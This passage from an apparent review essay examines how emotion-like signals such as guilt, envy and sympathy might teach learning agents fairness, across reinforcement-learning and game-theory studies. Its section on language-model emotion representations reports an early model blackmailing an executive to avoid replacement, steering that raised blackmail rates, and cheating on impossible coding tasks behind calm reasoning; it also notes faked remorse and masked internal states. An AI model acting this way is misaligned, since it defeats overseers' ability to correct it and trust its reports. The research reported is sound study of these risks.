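The theory allows for both kinds of value but does not specify what makes a concept become one or the other. Sotala concedes that it is not yet specific enough to make new predictions and does not fully explain inner conflict, such as when an addict wants a drug but wishes he didn't. The theory fits Haidt's intuition-based account of moral judgment well but would not have predicted that less emotional people tend to give more utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas.

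Sotala also admits that his account concentrates on liking something, which depends on separate brain processes from wanting it. He does so because he suspects liking is closer to what people truly value. This limit is especially relevant to machines. A's estimates are more like wanting because they determine what it chooses, and nothing in A obviously corresponds to liking.

### Morality based on a robot's own needs

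*Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* (Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues, 2016) starts with the body. The proposed robot would have simulated hormones and internal variables that it must keep within bounds, so things could go well or badly for it before anyone taught it about right and wrong. It would then learn by interacting with people and watching them. In the main example, the robot sees one person hit another. It should recognize pain in the victim's cry or face, see who caused it, react with something like anger or compassion, and reproach the attacker or get in the way.

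They list seven abilities this requires: values based in the robot's body, development through interaction, social emotions, learning by observation, perceiving causes, learning what actions lead to, and working out other agents' goals. Some of these would fill gaps in the simpler accounts of emotion. Perceiving causes would help B tell whether a cheat or a frost was to blame. Learning by observation would let the robot lower the value it assigns to hitting people without hitting anyone.

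Other parts of the plan are less convincing. Balkenius and colleagues treat shame as the expectation of social punishment, so a robot that was sure nobody would find out what it had done would have no reason for shame. The robot's own needs are also a limited guide to people's needs. A robot that has run low on power has some basis for understanding hunger, but much less for understanding humiliation.

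They admit that the robot would struggle to see why flying a flag upside down offends people, because the offense depends on what the flag stands for, and that it would need language for subtler norms. It would also pick up its morals from the humans around it, who may be poor models. They only outlined the approach and did not test it on a robot.

### Emotion representations in language models

Language models have internal states that serve some of the functions of emotions. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories in which characters felt each of 171 emotions, then recorded its internal activity as it processed them. They then subtracted the average across all the emotions to get a characteristic pattern, or vector, for each one.

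These vectors group situations somewhat as appraisal does. The guilt vector became active when a user had forgotten their mother's birthday and gone to a party, although the message never mentioned guilt. When only the amount of Tylenol a user had taken was changed in a message, the fear vector became more active as the dose became dangerous.

The vectors also affect what the model does. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between pairs of activities and amplified one vector at a time as it read some of the options. Amplifying "blissful" raised an option's preference score by an average of 212 points, while amplifying "hostile" lowered it by 303. In another test, an early version of the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering the model towards desperation and away from calm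 raised its rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and that steering it the other way reduced the rate to zero.

This is good evidence that a state inside a machine can affect behavior in some of the ways an emotion does, whether or not the machine feels it. The moral effects are less encouraging. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary of the same research, reports that moderate anger and reduced nervousness also increased blackmail. Amplifying desperation made the model cheat more on impossible programming tasks, sometimes while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. An emotional upbringing would have to strengthen particular emotions in particular situations, since making an agent more emotional in general could easily make it behave worse.

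The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross doubt that these states are emotions. They think an emotion has to involve interpreting a situation and then reorganizing how the mind works. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while. They find partial evidence of interpretation in Claude but no evidence of this reorganization. They don't think an emotion requires a body or conscious feeling, and they would count the collective fear of a group under threat as an emotion.

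They are right that changes in a model's output do not establish such a reorganization. But they also claim that Claude's attention does not narrow, which the results they discuss do not establish either. A language model's network has a fixed structure while it runs, but what the model attends to depends on the preceding text. Researchers could test whether amplifying fear makes the model's attention concentrate on threats.

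*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent the fear of a user or a fictional character without having any fear of its own. Better evidence that an emotion belongs to the model would be a state that followed the model's own history and could not be fully explained by what it had read about human emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that their emotion vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text. They also looked for a lasting emotional state belonging to one speaker but found no convincing evidence of one, though the model may be able to recover such a state from earlier text when needed.

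The berry agents have the opposite limitation. A's guilt depends on A's own actions, but it is only a shortfall multiplied by a weight. An agent that learned to be fair through guilt would probably need both a rich concept of guilt and a reliable link between that concept and its own actions.

### Whether the emotion must be felt

Some philosophers think that a moral agent must feel emotions, not just have states that serve the same functions. In *Moral Zombies* (2021), Carissa Véliz argues that nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having experienced pain, and that beings that feel nothing cannot value anything. On this view, A might learn to leave B five berries but could not understand why it should.

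That may well be true of A, and it is a good reason not to call A a moral agent or hold it responsible. It is a weaker reason to expect A to behave unfairly, which would follow only if feeling affected what A does in new situations. It might, if remembering how it felt to be hurt helps people recognize unfamiliar kinds of harm. A functionalist, who thinks that mental states are defined by what they do, would answer that the help comes from information in the memory, which an unfelt state could carry just as well. An experiment to decide between these views is hard to design because nobody knows how to add feeling to a program without changing anything else. Feeling is clearly not enough to make an agent treat others well, though, since people with psychopathic traits can feel pain themselves and still care little about causing it.

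### The ethics of causing distress

The proposal teaches fairness by repeatedly putting agents into bad states, which could be wrong if the agents feel them. If agents might feel these states, and suffering matters no matter who suffers, a large training run could do serious harm. For example, if a run includes ten million episodes of guilt and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the agents can suffer, the expected number of episodes of suffering is ten thousand.

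Brian Tomasik argued in 2014 that even the simple reinforcement learning agents of the time deserved a very small amount of moral concern. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2021) called for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it. The problem is most serious for anyone who agrees with Véliz, because this training could then give moral understanding only to agents that it could also hurt.

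One reply is that a simulated emotion is not an emotion. "A weather simulation does not create rain," Broekens writes, and he holds that machines cannot feel anything, at least for now. But a simulated calculator really adds, and the dispute is over whether emotion is more like rain or like addition. Broekens thinks that any naturally evolved species that can learn from delayed rewards must have some rudimentary form of joy and distress. In his theory, those animals differ from machines mainly in that their rewards are grounded in a living body. The robot that Balkenius and colleagues describe would have a partial substitute for a living body, and they accept that people might come to treat such robots as beings whose interests matter.

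If distress is a prediction error, a designer cannot remove it by adding the same amount to every reward. Adding 10 to every reward in the berry field would mean that A never receives a negative reward, and A's choice between the two actions would stay the same, but so would its prediction errors. An agent that expects 15 and gets 12 has the same error of −3 as one that expects 5 and gets 2.

A child who is made to feel guilty benefits because she grows up able to live with other people, but a training agent may go through millions of such episodes and then be deleted. This difference weakens one argument defenders of the proposal might make, that parents also make children feel guilty and most people accept this in moderation.

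Some precautions would be easy to take. The guilt in the berry field could be weaker, since any weight above 1 makes splitting the better choice and a weight of 2 is twice as strong as it needs to be. Agents could also learn partly by watching scripted characters, which only act out their distress. But training A not to look distressed would be a mistake. Anthropic warns that a model trained to suppress emotional expression may learn to mask the underlying state without losing it. Its designers would then be less likely to notice that something was wrong.

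## Fairness as the agent's own emotional reward

The guilt penalty in the berry field is based on a fair share of five berries for B. Five seems obvious only because the example leaves out most of what people argue about when they divide things, such as who did the work and who is hungry.

### Five ideas of a fair share

Suppose A picked eight of the ten berries and B picked two. B has been ill and needs seven berries to get through the day, while A needs only three. That morning, they agreed that A would take six because they were using A's basket.

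If shares should be equal, A and B get five each. If they should match contributions, A gets eight and B gets two. If they should match needs, A gets three and B gets seven. If they should follow the agreement, A gets six and B gets four. Other people think fairness depends on the procedure. If A and B had drawn lots for each berry with equal chances, these people would call the result fair even if A won nine.

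Most people rely on all of these ideas at different times. Friends split a taxi fare equally, a firm pays people for the hours they work, and a hospital treats the sickest patients first. An agent that had learned only one of the ideas would often be unfair. In a simple training world, the different ideas may all lead to the same division, so equal shares can be a proxy for fairness.

Most experiments that give agents envy or guilt define fairness as equal or nearly equal shares, partly for convenience. A program can check for equality using only each agent's total. Rewarding contributions would require a record of who did what, and enforcing agreements would require a record of what the agents had promised each other.

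### The Fehr-Schmidt formula

In 1999, the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a formula for inequity aversion, a preference under which people lose something whenever their share is smaller or larger than someone else's. For two people, i and j, it gives i's utility, a measure of how good the outcome is for i overall:

U = xᵢ − a·max(xⱼ − xᵢ, 0) − b·max(xᵢ − xⱼ, 0)

Here *xᵢ* and *xⱼ* are the two shares. For every unit of the gap between them, *i* loses *a* points if *j* has more and *b* points if *i* has more. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) treats *a* as a crude model of envy and *b* as a crude model of guilt. Fehr and Schmidt thought that *a* is usually larger than *b* because most people mind being behind more than being ahead, though the evidence for this is mixed.

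Suppose A can divide ten berries however it likes and B has no say. An equal split gives A a utility of 5. Keeping everything gives A ten berries but puts it ten ahead of B, so its utility is 10 − 10b. That is 4 when b is 0.6, so A shares equally, and 6 when b is 0.4, so A keeps everything. A's choice changes at b = 0.5, because each berry it hands over lowers its utility by 1 but narrows the gap by 2, which raises its utility by 2b.

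By the same arithmetic, A either shares equally or gives nothing, except at exactly 0.5. People are less consistent, and in the laboratory version of this choice, which economists call the dictator game, most players give away between 10% and 50% of the money.

Envy makes no difference to A here because A is never behind, but it can matter a great deal to B. If A takes eight berries and leaves two, B's utility is 2 − 6a. With a above 1/3, this is negative, so B would rather see all ten berries destroyed. (The formula explains in this way why people turn down low offers in the ultimatum game, where a refusal leaves both players with nothing.)

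The formula leaves out where the berries came from. If A picked all ten while B slept, an A with b at 0.6 still gives B five, and an envious B still minds getting four. A designer could subtract A's effort from A's share. If the effort were equivalent to two berries, A would take six and B four, for a net gain of four each. That compensates A for the effort, but B still gets four berries for sleeping, and anyone who thinks shares should depend on contribution would object. The formula also leaves out need and agreements. It describes a dislike of inequality, which is the same as a dislike of unfairness only when equal shares are fair.

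### Envy and guilt in groups of agents

Hughes and colleagues gave this preference to groups of five learning agents in two video games. Both games are social dilemmas, in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but everyone does badly if all of them do. In Cleanup, agents get a reward of 1 for each apple they eat, but the apples stop growing when waste fills a river. Cleaning the river brings no reward and takes an agent away from the orchard. In Harvest, apples regrow only near other apples, so a patch never recovers once the agents have eaten all its apples. In both games, an agent can give up 1 point of reward to reduce another agent's reward by 50.

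Agents eat at different moments, so comparing their rewards at a single instant would make little sense. Hughes and colleagues instead kept a running total for each agent, with older rewards gradually fading, and let every agent see all the totals. The penalty applies at every step while a gap lasts, so even a small weight can lead to a large total penalty. Suppose the totals fade by 5% a step and b is 0.05. An agent that gets one apple ahead of all the others loses 0.05 on the first step, slightly less on the next, and about 1 in total, which cancels the reward from the apple.

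Ordinary agents did badly in both games. Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where two agents in each group of five guilty agents came to clean the river regularly and the group ate well. Envy did not help there. In Harvest, guilt helped only a little, while a single envious agent among the five could protect the apples by fining the others for taking too many, but the fines destroyed a large part of what the group had gained.

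Much of the benefit came from the timing of the emotions. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the guilt in Cleanup or the envy in Harvest, the improvement disappeared. Selfish behavior in these games does damage slowly, so a learning agent has trouble connecting the damage with its cause. Guilt and envy come immediately and act as an early warning. The agents may therefore have learned partly what was good for them in the long run. In Harvest, at least, even a selfish agent with more foresight would have some reason to leave apples on the trees.

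In simpler games, the preference also changed agents' goals. In one, all the apples start in one agent's room, and that agent can press a button to send the uneaten ones to another agent. Ordinary agents did not press it, but guilty agents often did, even though this could only leave them with fewer apples. In another game, envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer agent's apples, although they gained nothing by doing so.

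Hughes and colleagues describe their guilty agents as "quite exploitable". Guilt produced cooperation only when most of the group had it, because agents without guilt could leave the cleaning to the guilty agents.

### Agents in unequal positions

These agents were all alike, so one with more apples than the others had usually been greedier or done less work. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) used a version of Harvest with unequal agents, in which five earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. With the Fehr-Schmidt preference, the penalty for earning less than others was so heavy that the low earners stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. Under a different rule that also favored equal rewards, the low earners attacked the high earners, which narrowed the gap in rewards.

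They explain the problem with a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners can each stay silent or betray the other. One has a previous conviction, which adds five years to any sentence. If this prisoner betrays a silent partner, the betrayer serves five years and the partner serves three. If the prisoners were agents that compared only their sentences, they would treat the betrayer as the victim, and the silent partner would feel guilty.

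Demir and colleagues therefore place each outcome on the agent's own scale:

adjusted total = (total − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

On this kind of scale, the betrayer scores 1 and the silent partner scores 0, so the guilt correctly goes to the betrayer. Agents whose actions had larger effects were also given a stronger social preference, and agents could learn about each other's totals only from agents they could see. In a game of collecting colored coins, where taking the other agent's color hurts it, both agents learned to take only their own. In Harvest, low earners no longer singled out high earners to attack.

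They motivate this correction with the example of taxes. A flat tax weighs most heavily on people with low incomes, while a progressive tax takes account of what people can afford. But on the adjusted scale, if one agent can earn up to 100 and another up to 10, then 50 and 5 count as equal, and the poorer agent has nothing to envy. This is a sensible way to work out who is cooperating, but as an account of fair shares it leaves in place whatever inequality the agents started with. The stronger preference for powerful agents is closer to progressive taxation, but the designer has to set it by hand.

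### Altruism and fairness

An agent could also gain directly whenever another agent does well. This is altruism, and it requires no comparison between the two. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined it with a preference for equality in a single formula:

u = (s·xᵢ^ρ + (1 − s)·xⱼ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number s sets how selfish the agent is. Lowering ρ, which is at most 1, makes unequal outcomes less attractive. For their main test in Cleanup, Wei and colleagues set s to 0.3 and ρ to 0.2. With these settings, an agent free to divide ten berries would keep about 2.6 and give away 7.4. That is generous rather than fair, but two such agents can end up with similar amounts because each is generous to the other.

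The test had two agents and a cleaning tool that failed half the time. The new agents both did substantial cleaning in nine of ten training runs, compared with two of ten for inequity-averse agents and none for ordinary agents. They also earned about twice as much in total as the inequity-averse pairs. When the tool worked normally, the lead was smaller, at six runs to three. The new agents also took account of future rewards, whereas the inequity-averse ones compared past rewards. Timing mattered a lot in Hughes and colleagues' work, so this could explain part of the difference in results.

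Wei and colleagues then varied the two preferences separately. More altruistic agents cleaned more, but extreme altruism made their rewards very unequal. A stronger preference for equality evened out both the rewards and the work without changing the total amount of cleaning.

### Judging others by oneself

Agents in these experiments can usually access one another's rewards, but neither people nor a robot working among them could directly observe how much someone else is enjoying a meal. The robot might instead estimate how another agent is doing by imagining itself in that agent's place.

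Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019), in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, built an early version of this. A simulated robot learned a value function for itself in the usual way. It then imagined swapping places with another agent and used its own value function to judge the result. A selfishness weight set how much each estimate counted:

combined value = s × own value + (1 − s) × value after swapping places

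In one small world, a robot and a cat could injure each other by colliding. The cat was the only danger, so selfish robots survived longer by injuring it. Less selfish robots learned more slowly but eventually survived without harming the cat. In a second world, a robot and a human collected nine batteries. The first battery was worth 1 to whoever took it, the second 0.9, and so on. Their rewards were most equal when s was 0.5. At 0.25, the robot took less than the human.

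The robot that weighed both sides equally was maximizing the total value of the batteries, and it divided them evenly because each battery a collector took was worth less than the one before. If one collector takes all nine, they are worth 5.4. If one takes five and the other four, they are worth 7.4 altogether. Had every battery been worth 1, the total would have been 9 however the batteries were divided, and the robot would have had no reason to prefer an even split.

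Bussmann and colleagues programmed the swap by hand, and the robot could carry it out even when the cat was out of sight. The robot also judged the cat by the robot's own standards. They point out that a robot may gain from plugging itself into a wall, but a cat would not.

In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026), the agents learn more of this process. Each agent learns to predict its own reward from what it observes and does, then uses the same predictor to estimate the other agents' rewards. During training, it receives the others' observations and actions but never their rewards. In one game with five agents, at least three must pull a lever at the same moment, losing 1 each, so that the others can leave and earn 10 each. Ordinary agents never learned to pull it. The best of the new agents reached the maximum total of 17 (two agents earning 10 each,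 minus the three losses of 1).

In their version of Cleanup, a benevolent group could be very unequal. The most productive agents in the comparison had access to each other's true rewards and gained whenever the average reward of the others rose, however unequal those rewards were. Together they collected 1,530 apples, but the poorest agent got nothing, and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Agents that combined inequity aversion with the new method each did about a fifth of the cleaning and ate about a fifth of the apples. They collected about 12% less in total, which seems a small loss for such a large improvement in how they shared.

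Inequity aversion worked less well with the true rewards. An agent that has just eaten looks far ahead of one that is cleaning, even though apples are about to grow for the cleaner too. When their guilt was strong enough, the agents stopped eating. Mohamed and colleagues corrected this by adding an estimate of each agent's future prospects. But when agents could see only part of the map, the estimate became misleading and the inequity-averse agents stopped cooperating.

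In another experiment, two of the five agents valued apples twice as much as the others did. No version of the training led agents to take this into account, whether or not they could see the true rewards. The two agents ate about as many apples as everyone else and so received about twice the reward. If the extra value stood for hunger, these groups would have failed to share according to need.

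### How strong guilt should be, and towards whom

Designers usually choose the strength of an agent's guilt by trial and error. Mehta and Shah instead estimated it from people's happiness ratings. They measured guilt as how much more participants' happiness fell when a partner lost money through the participant's choice than when the partner had made the choice. The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.44). The paper's subtitle describes the method as "neurally grounded", but the calculation used only choices and happiness ratings, not brain scans.

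The penalty also doesn't measure unfairness, because it depends on how far the partner's payout falls below the gamble's average. An agent that gambles therefore receives the same penalty when both agents lose as when only its partner does. The gap between the two agents' rewards shrank from 2.55 with no guilt to 1.55 with the estimated guilt weight. But the safe option paid both agents the same, so anything that made them choose it more often would have had a similar effect.

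Collins (2025), in *Human Influences on Decision Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, describes agents that penalize themselves for failing to help when helping would have required little sacrifice. They learned to share food in fewer trials than ordinary agents, though they relied on hand-written rules for that world to determine when they should have helped. Collins also tested emotion as a passing state in a negotiation game, where bad results made agents more likely to act out of spite and good results made them more likely to accept equal outcomes. Groups with these moods had less inequality than groups whose preferences stayed fixed.

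Even well-calibrated guilt might not last in a population where others can exploit it. In *Co-evolution of Social and Non-Social Guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2023) studied when guilt lasts, using pairs of agents that play ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, an agent can cooperate, which lowers its own payoff by c and raises its partner's by a larger amount b, or defect, which changes neither payoff. Agents then tend to copy the strategies of others who scored well, so behavior spreads by imitation rather than through a value function.

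Some agents always cooperate and others always defect, and neither kind feels guilt. The rest defect at first and then lose some of their payoff to guilt, and some of them switch to cooperating. An agent with non-social guilt feels it whatever its partner does. An agent with social guilt gives up a little more of its payoff to find out about its partner, and feels no guilt towards one that defects without remorse.

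When every agent could meet every other, only social guilt lasted. Agents with non-social guilt went on cooperating with remorseless defectors, which exploited them. For agents with social guilt who reform to have the advantage over every kind of defector, guilt has to cost them more than cooperating does, much as A's guilt has to outweigh the extra berries. It also has to satisfy

g + (n + 1)·k < (n − 1)·(b − c)

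where g is the cost of guilt, k is the extra cost per round of finding out about the partner, and n is the number of rounds. With ten rounds, a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, g can be anywhere between 1 and 9 if finding out is free. If it costs 0.5 a round, the upper limit falls to 3.5.

Even within these limits, cooperation peaked when guilt reduced an agent's payoff by about as much as cooperating did. When the loss from guilt was large, agents that always cooperated did better than those that felt guilt after a first offense, so the constant cooperators spread. Defectors that felt no guilt then had many cooperators to exploit. Guilt survived over a much wider range of losses when agents met only their neighbors, because guilty agents formed clusters. Even non-social guilt could then persist.

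In this model, an agent that gives up some of its payoff to find out whether its partner is guilty always gets the right answer. In Science News' *Can AI ‘feel’ guilt?*, the philosopher Sarita Rosenstock points out that for a chatbot, "it's basically free for it to say I'm sorry." A badly behaved system could fake remorse and then offend again. Social guilt would protect agents from such a system only if they could check that its guilt had caused it a real loss.

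### Sympathy and favoritism

Sympathy can make people less fair. *Empathy, Altruism, and Group Identification* explains that the psychologist Daniel Batson uses "empathy" to mean concern for someone in need, including sympathy and compassion. In *Immorality From Empathy-Induced Altruism*, Batson (1995) reported two experiments in which this concern led people to favor one person unfairly.

In one experiment, volunteers listened to an interview with Sheri Summers, whom they believed to be a seriously ill child on a charity's waiting list. Some were told to stay objective, and others to imagine how she felt. They could then move her into a group that would get help immediately, ahead of children with a stronger claim. About a third of the objective listeners moved her, compared with nearly three-quarters of those who imagined her feelings.

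In the other experiment, volunteers made a decision that affected other participants' welfare, and empathy again led to favoritism. The volunteers who showed favoritism still agreed that it was less fair. In Rest's terms, their moral judgment was intact, but empathy gave them a competing motive.

Sympathy may also affect what people see as unfair. In *Empathic concern for violators modulates victims’ evaluation of third-party punishment outcomes* (2026), 27 participants rated a 90–10 division as fairer when they felt empathy for the person who had treated them unfairly (an average of 2.16, compared with 1.15). Their moral outrage also fell, from 6.30 to 4.94. An agent with this kind of sympathy might come to tolerate bad treatment.

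Some artificial sympathy has a similar bias built in. The agents of Chen and Wang (2019), in *Reaching Cooperation using Emerging Empathy and Counter-empathy*, care most about others whose recent rewards resemble their own. With rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 and a steady gap between two agents, the weight one gives the other's reward is

weight = 1 − 2 × gap

When the gap exceeds 0.5, the weight is negative, and a rich agent gains when a poor one loses. In a hunting game, this preference helped strong agents team up with weak ones. Chen and Wang also report completely fair divisions in the ultimatum game. But if an agent could divide a total of 1 freely and repeatedly, the formula would give it the same utility for keeping everything as for sharing equally.

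Impartial sympathy prevents favoritism, but on its own it gives no special weight to those who have least. A defender of sympathy can reply that Batson's volunteers heard only from Sheri, and that their sympathies might have balanced out if they had also listened to each of the other children. This balance is easier to arrange in a program, which can give equal weight to everyone it affects. The benevolent agents in Cleanup did give the others equal weight, however, and the poorest still ended up with nothing.

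The defender can also fairly reply that the game was unrealistic, because an apple was worth the same to an agent that had eaten hundreds as to one that had eaten none. If apples had lost value as an agent ate more of them, as the batteries did, a benevolent group would have had a reason to feed its poorest member. Sympathy can therefore lead to fairly equal shares when it covers everyone and extra goods matter less to those who already have plenty. It would still do little for contributions or agreements.

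It is also unclear how much sympathy increases generosity. In *Empathy promotes altruistic behavior in economic interactions* (2016), 50 participants played the dictator game after watching videos of people who were suffering or going about their day, and the paper reports that empathy increased giving. *Experimentally Induced Empathy Has No Impact on Generosity* (2019) reports no such effect in a dictator game played for real money after an exercise in taking the other player's perspective.

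*Emotion regulation of others’ positive and negative emotions* describes later experiments by Batson and colleagues in which participants assigned the more desirable of two tasks to themselves or to another person. Imagining the other person's feelings made them more likely to give up the better task, but imagining themselves in that person's place did not. Bussmann's robot and Mohamed and colleagues' agents imagine themselves in the other's place. The human result may not carry over to them, because their designers decide how much the imagined reward counts. But these agents can still be wrong about what the other wants, and stronger sympathy would then make them act on that mistake more often.

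## Fairness learned from other agents' emotional reactions

An agent that imagines itself in another's place can be wrong about what the other wants, and the other's reaction could correct the mistake. If A prefers sweet berries and B prefers sour ones, B's disappointment at a pile of sweet berries gives A information about B's preferences that A's own value function lacks. In this version of the proposal, A has no built-in guilt and learns to share because of what B does when B is upset.

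### The ultimatum game and the dictator game

Economists study such reactions with the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, offers to split a sum of money with another, the responder. Both get their shares if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything otherwise. Responders who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and proposers who knew this would offer as little as possible. In practice, proposers usually offer about half, and responders often refuse offers below 30%.

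A proposer who offers half may want to be fair or may only fear a refusal. In the dictator game, the other player cannot refuse, so a dictator's gift is better evidence of a wish to be fair.

Happiness makes responders more likely to accept low offers, while anger, sadness and disgust make them more likely to refuse. Experimenters usually create the mood beforehand, by showing a film clip or asking people to recall something that happened to them, so it often has nothing to do with the offer.

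### Training a proposer on a simulated responder

In *Cognitive Models as Simulators*, Nobandegani, Shultz and Rish (2022) trained agents to be proposers. The agents played against a program that imitates how people respond to offers, because having people play thousands of rounds would be slow and expensive.

The simulated responder compares each offer with what it expected and accepts if the offer seems better on average. It counts losses more heavily than gains (loss aversion). Mood affects only this loss aversion, which increases in a negative mood and decreases in a positive one.

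In a simplified example with made-up numbers, B thinks it should get either two berries or five, with equal chances, and A offers four. That is a gain of two or a loss of one. If B counts losses one and a half times, the average is (2 − 1.5)/2 = 0.25, and B accepts. In a worse mood, B might count losses three times, which makes the average (2 − 3)/2 = −0.5, and B refuses the same offer. The actual program estimates the average from a limited number of random samples, so an agent may accept an offer in one round and refuse it in the next.

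The proposer can offer any multiple of 10% of the money, from nothing to everything, and starts with no idea what the responder will accept. It counts the acceptances and refusals of each offer. Before every round, it guesses each offer's chance of acceptance by drawing a random number from the range that fits the record so far. It then calculates

score = value of the share it would keep × guessed chance of acceptance

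and makes the offer with the highest score. At first it has little to go on, so its guesses vary widely and it tries many different offers. As the counts grow, the guesses settle down and the proposer sticks to what has paid best. This method is called Thompson sampling.

Ten proposers each played 10,000 rounds against a responder in a neutral mood and came to offer half the money. In separate runs of 100,000 rounds, proposers came to offer 60% to a responder in a negative mood and 40% to one in a positive mood.

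The following table shows how this can happen with ten berries. The acceptance chances are invented. Each chance is followed by the average number of berries A would keep per round, and the best result for each mood is in bold.

| A offers | Neutral B | B in a negative mood | B in a positive mood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10%: 0.8 | 0%: 0 | 30%: 2.4 |
| 3 | 30%: 2.1 | 10%: 0.7 | 60%: 4.2 |
| 4 | 70%: 4.2 | 30%: 1.8 | 90%: **5.4** |
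| 5 | 95%: **4.75** | 60%: 3.0 | 100%: 5.0 |
| 6 | 100%: 4.0 | 90%: **3.6** | 100%: 4.0 |
| 7 | 100%: 3.0 | 100%: 3.0 | 100%: 3.0 |

If B could not refuse an offer, A would do best by keeping all ten berries, and the same learning rule would lead it to do so.

### The price of acceptance

Nobandegani and colleagues describe their proposers as learning about fairness and adapting rationally to the responder's emotions. In a later workshop version, they call those emotions "implicit human feedback". The adaptation is rational for an agent whose goal is money, but the agent has learned only how much it must offer for the responder to accept. That amount happened to be half for a neutral responder and less for a cheerful one, who had done nothing to deserve less. No principle of equality, contribution, need or prior agreement justifies the difference.

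Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught* that a norm rules out some gains as reasons for acting, whereas a large enough gain can always outweigh a penalty.

The proposers did not learn to recognize emotions either. They recorded only acceptances and refusals, and each mood had its own training run, so no proposer had to tell an angry responder from a happy one. A proposer trained with an angry responder would at first offer 60% to a cheerful one too. It might take a long time to change, because its counts give old responses as much weight as new ones.

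Nobandegani and colleagues suggest that people may choose their offers in a similar way, by practicing on a mental model of the other person. Some people do seem to offer more just to get their offer accepted. *In-Organization Ethics Power-Allocation Mechanisms and Members' Decision-Making Behavior* reports an experiment in which proposers who had lied to gain power were less generous overall, but offered more when the receiver could refuse. Gaining acceptance can't be the only motive, though, because most people still give something in the dictator game, where the receiver can't refuse.

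A variant called the impunity game could show whether an agent cares about anger itself. If the responder refuses an offer, it loses its own share, but the proposer keeps the rest. The responder can be as angry as before, but its anger no longer reduces the proposer's payoff, so a proposer that cared only about its own payoff would offer nothing.

Training with real people would not solve this problem. *Characterizing Ultimatum Game responders*, a review of the human evidence, reports that people who saw their position as weak were more likely to accept unfair offers. An agent that learned from refusals would therefore learn to offer these people less.

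### Reactions as information

A can also learn from B's anger what other agents object to. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats disapproval mainly as information, which can influence anyone who sees it or hears about it through gossip. In standard reinforcement learning, only the agent that receives a penalty learns from it. If disapproval works as information, a third agent, C, could learn not to take eight berries by watching B shout at A.

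In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models can learn in this way. A model controls a newcomer in a small simulated place, such as a café or post office, where everyone is subject to a hidden norm, such as which door to leave by or what shape the queue should take. Whenever an agent breaks the norm, a red X marks that agent for one step. The newcomer has 200 steps to run its errands and work out the norm, and then has to follow it in new situations. All 50 norms are arbitrary so that models cannot rely on manners they already know.

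The best model completed its task without breaking the norm in 55.3% of test episodes. Models sometimes changed their behavior after getting an X themselves, but they learned little from seeing other agents get one. Further training hardly improved this. In the berry field, models like these might learn from B's anger only when it is directed at them.

Language models should recognize unfair shares more easily than a rule about doors, because their training data includes a great deal of writing about fairness. An agent that works out what upsets others has gained moral sensitivity only in the thin sense. It still needs a reason to care, which NormGym provides through a penalty for each X.

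### When approval becomes a value

Suppose A shares because B's acceptance or a teacher's approval has brought it rewards. To find out whether A also values sharing for itself, we could make those rewards unappealing to A and see whether it still shares. *On the origin of the reward function* (Rigoli, 2026) describes a similar experiment with rats. The rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave them the sugar water with a chemical that made them sick, so it lost its appeal. When the rats later got a lever that produced the cue but no sugar water, they pressed it repeatedly because the cue had become rewarding in itself.

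It matters that the rats were pressing a lever to get the cue. An agent may keep sharing for a while only because its estimates are out of date, as A did for three mornings after its teacher left, but outdated estimates would not lead A to learn a new way of helping. If A valued B having enough, it might learn to open a gate just because this let B reach the berries.

Rewards acquired in this way usually fade if the original reward never returns, though they may come back in a different setting. It is also unclear whether people can acquire abstract values this way. Rigoli suggests that someone who has come to enjoy religious services and traditional clothes might infer that they value tradition, but nobody has tested the idea. A would have to generalize in a similar way, from handing over berries to fairness.

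Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, built agents that can keep a value after the person who taught it has gone. A caregiver rewards an agent for behaving well. Meanwhile, the agent trains a second model, called an internal social reward model, to predict the caregiver's reward. When the caregiver leaves, the prediction takes the place of the missing reward. (The caregiver's approval is rewarding from the start, much as the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes thinks people have an innate drive for approval.)

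In the earlier example, A went back to taking eight berries once its teacher's approval stopped adding 4 to the reward for splitting. With an accurate internal model, A would keep giving itself the extra 4 and go on splitting.

In Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulations, ordinary agents unlearned what the caregiver had taught them, while agents with the internal model retained it. Agents with the internal model could also handle some new situations, such as doing a task with five blocks after learning it with one. In another task, an agent learned to help a second agent by moving a boulder.

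This works only if the internal model stops learning about approval when the caregiver leaves. Otherwise, each unrewarded split would lower its prediction, and the extra 4 would eventually shrink to zero.

*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* proposes a theory of empathy with a similar problem. In this theory, an agent learns to predict its own rewards, then responds to another agent's situation as if it were its own because the two look alike. But if the agent kept learning, it could discover that it gets no reward from another agent's meal. Mohamed and colleagues avoid this by training the predictor only on the agent's own experience, so nothing corrects its predictions about others.

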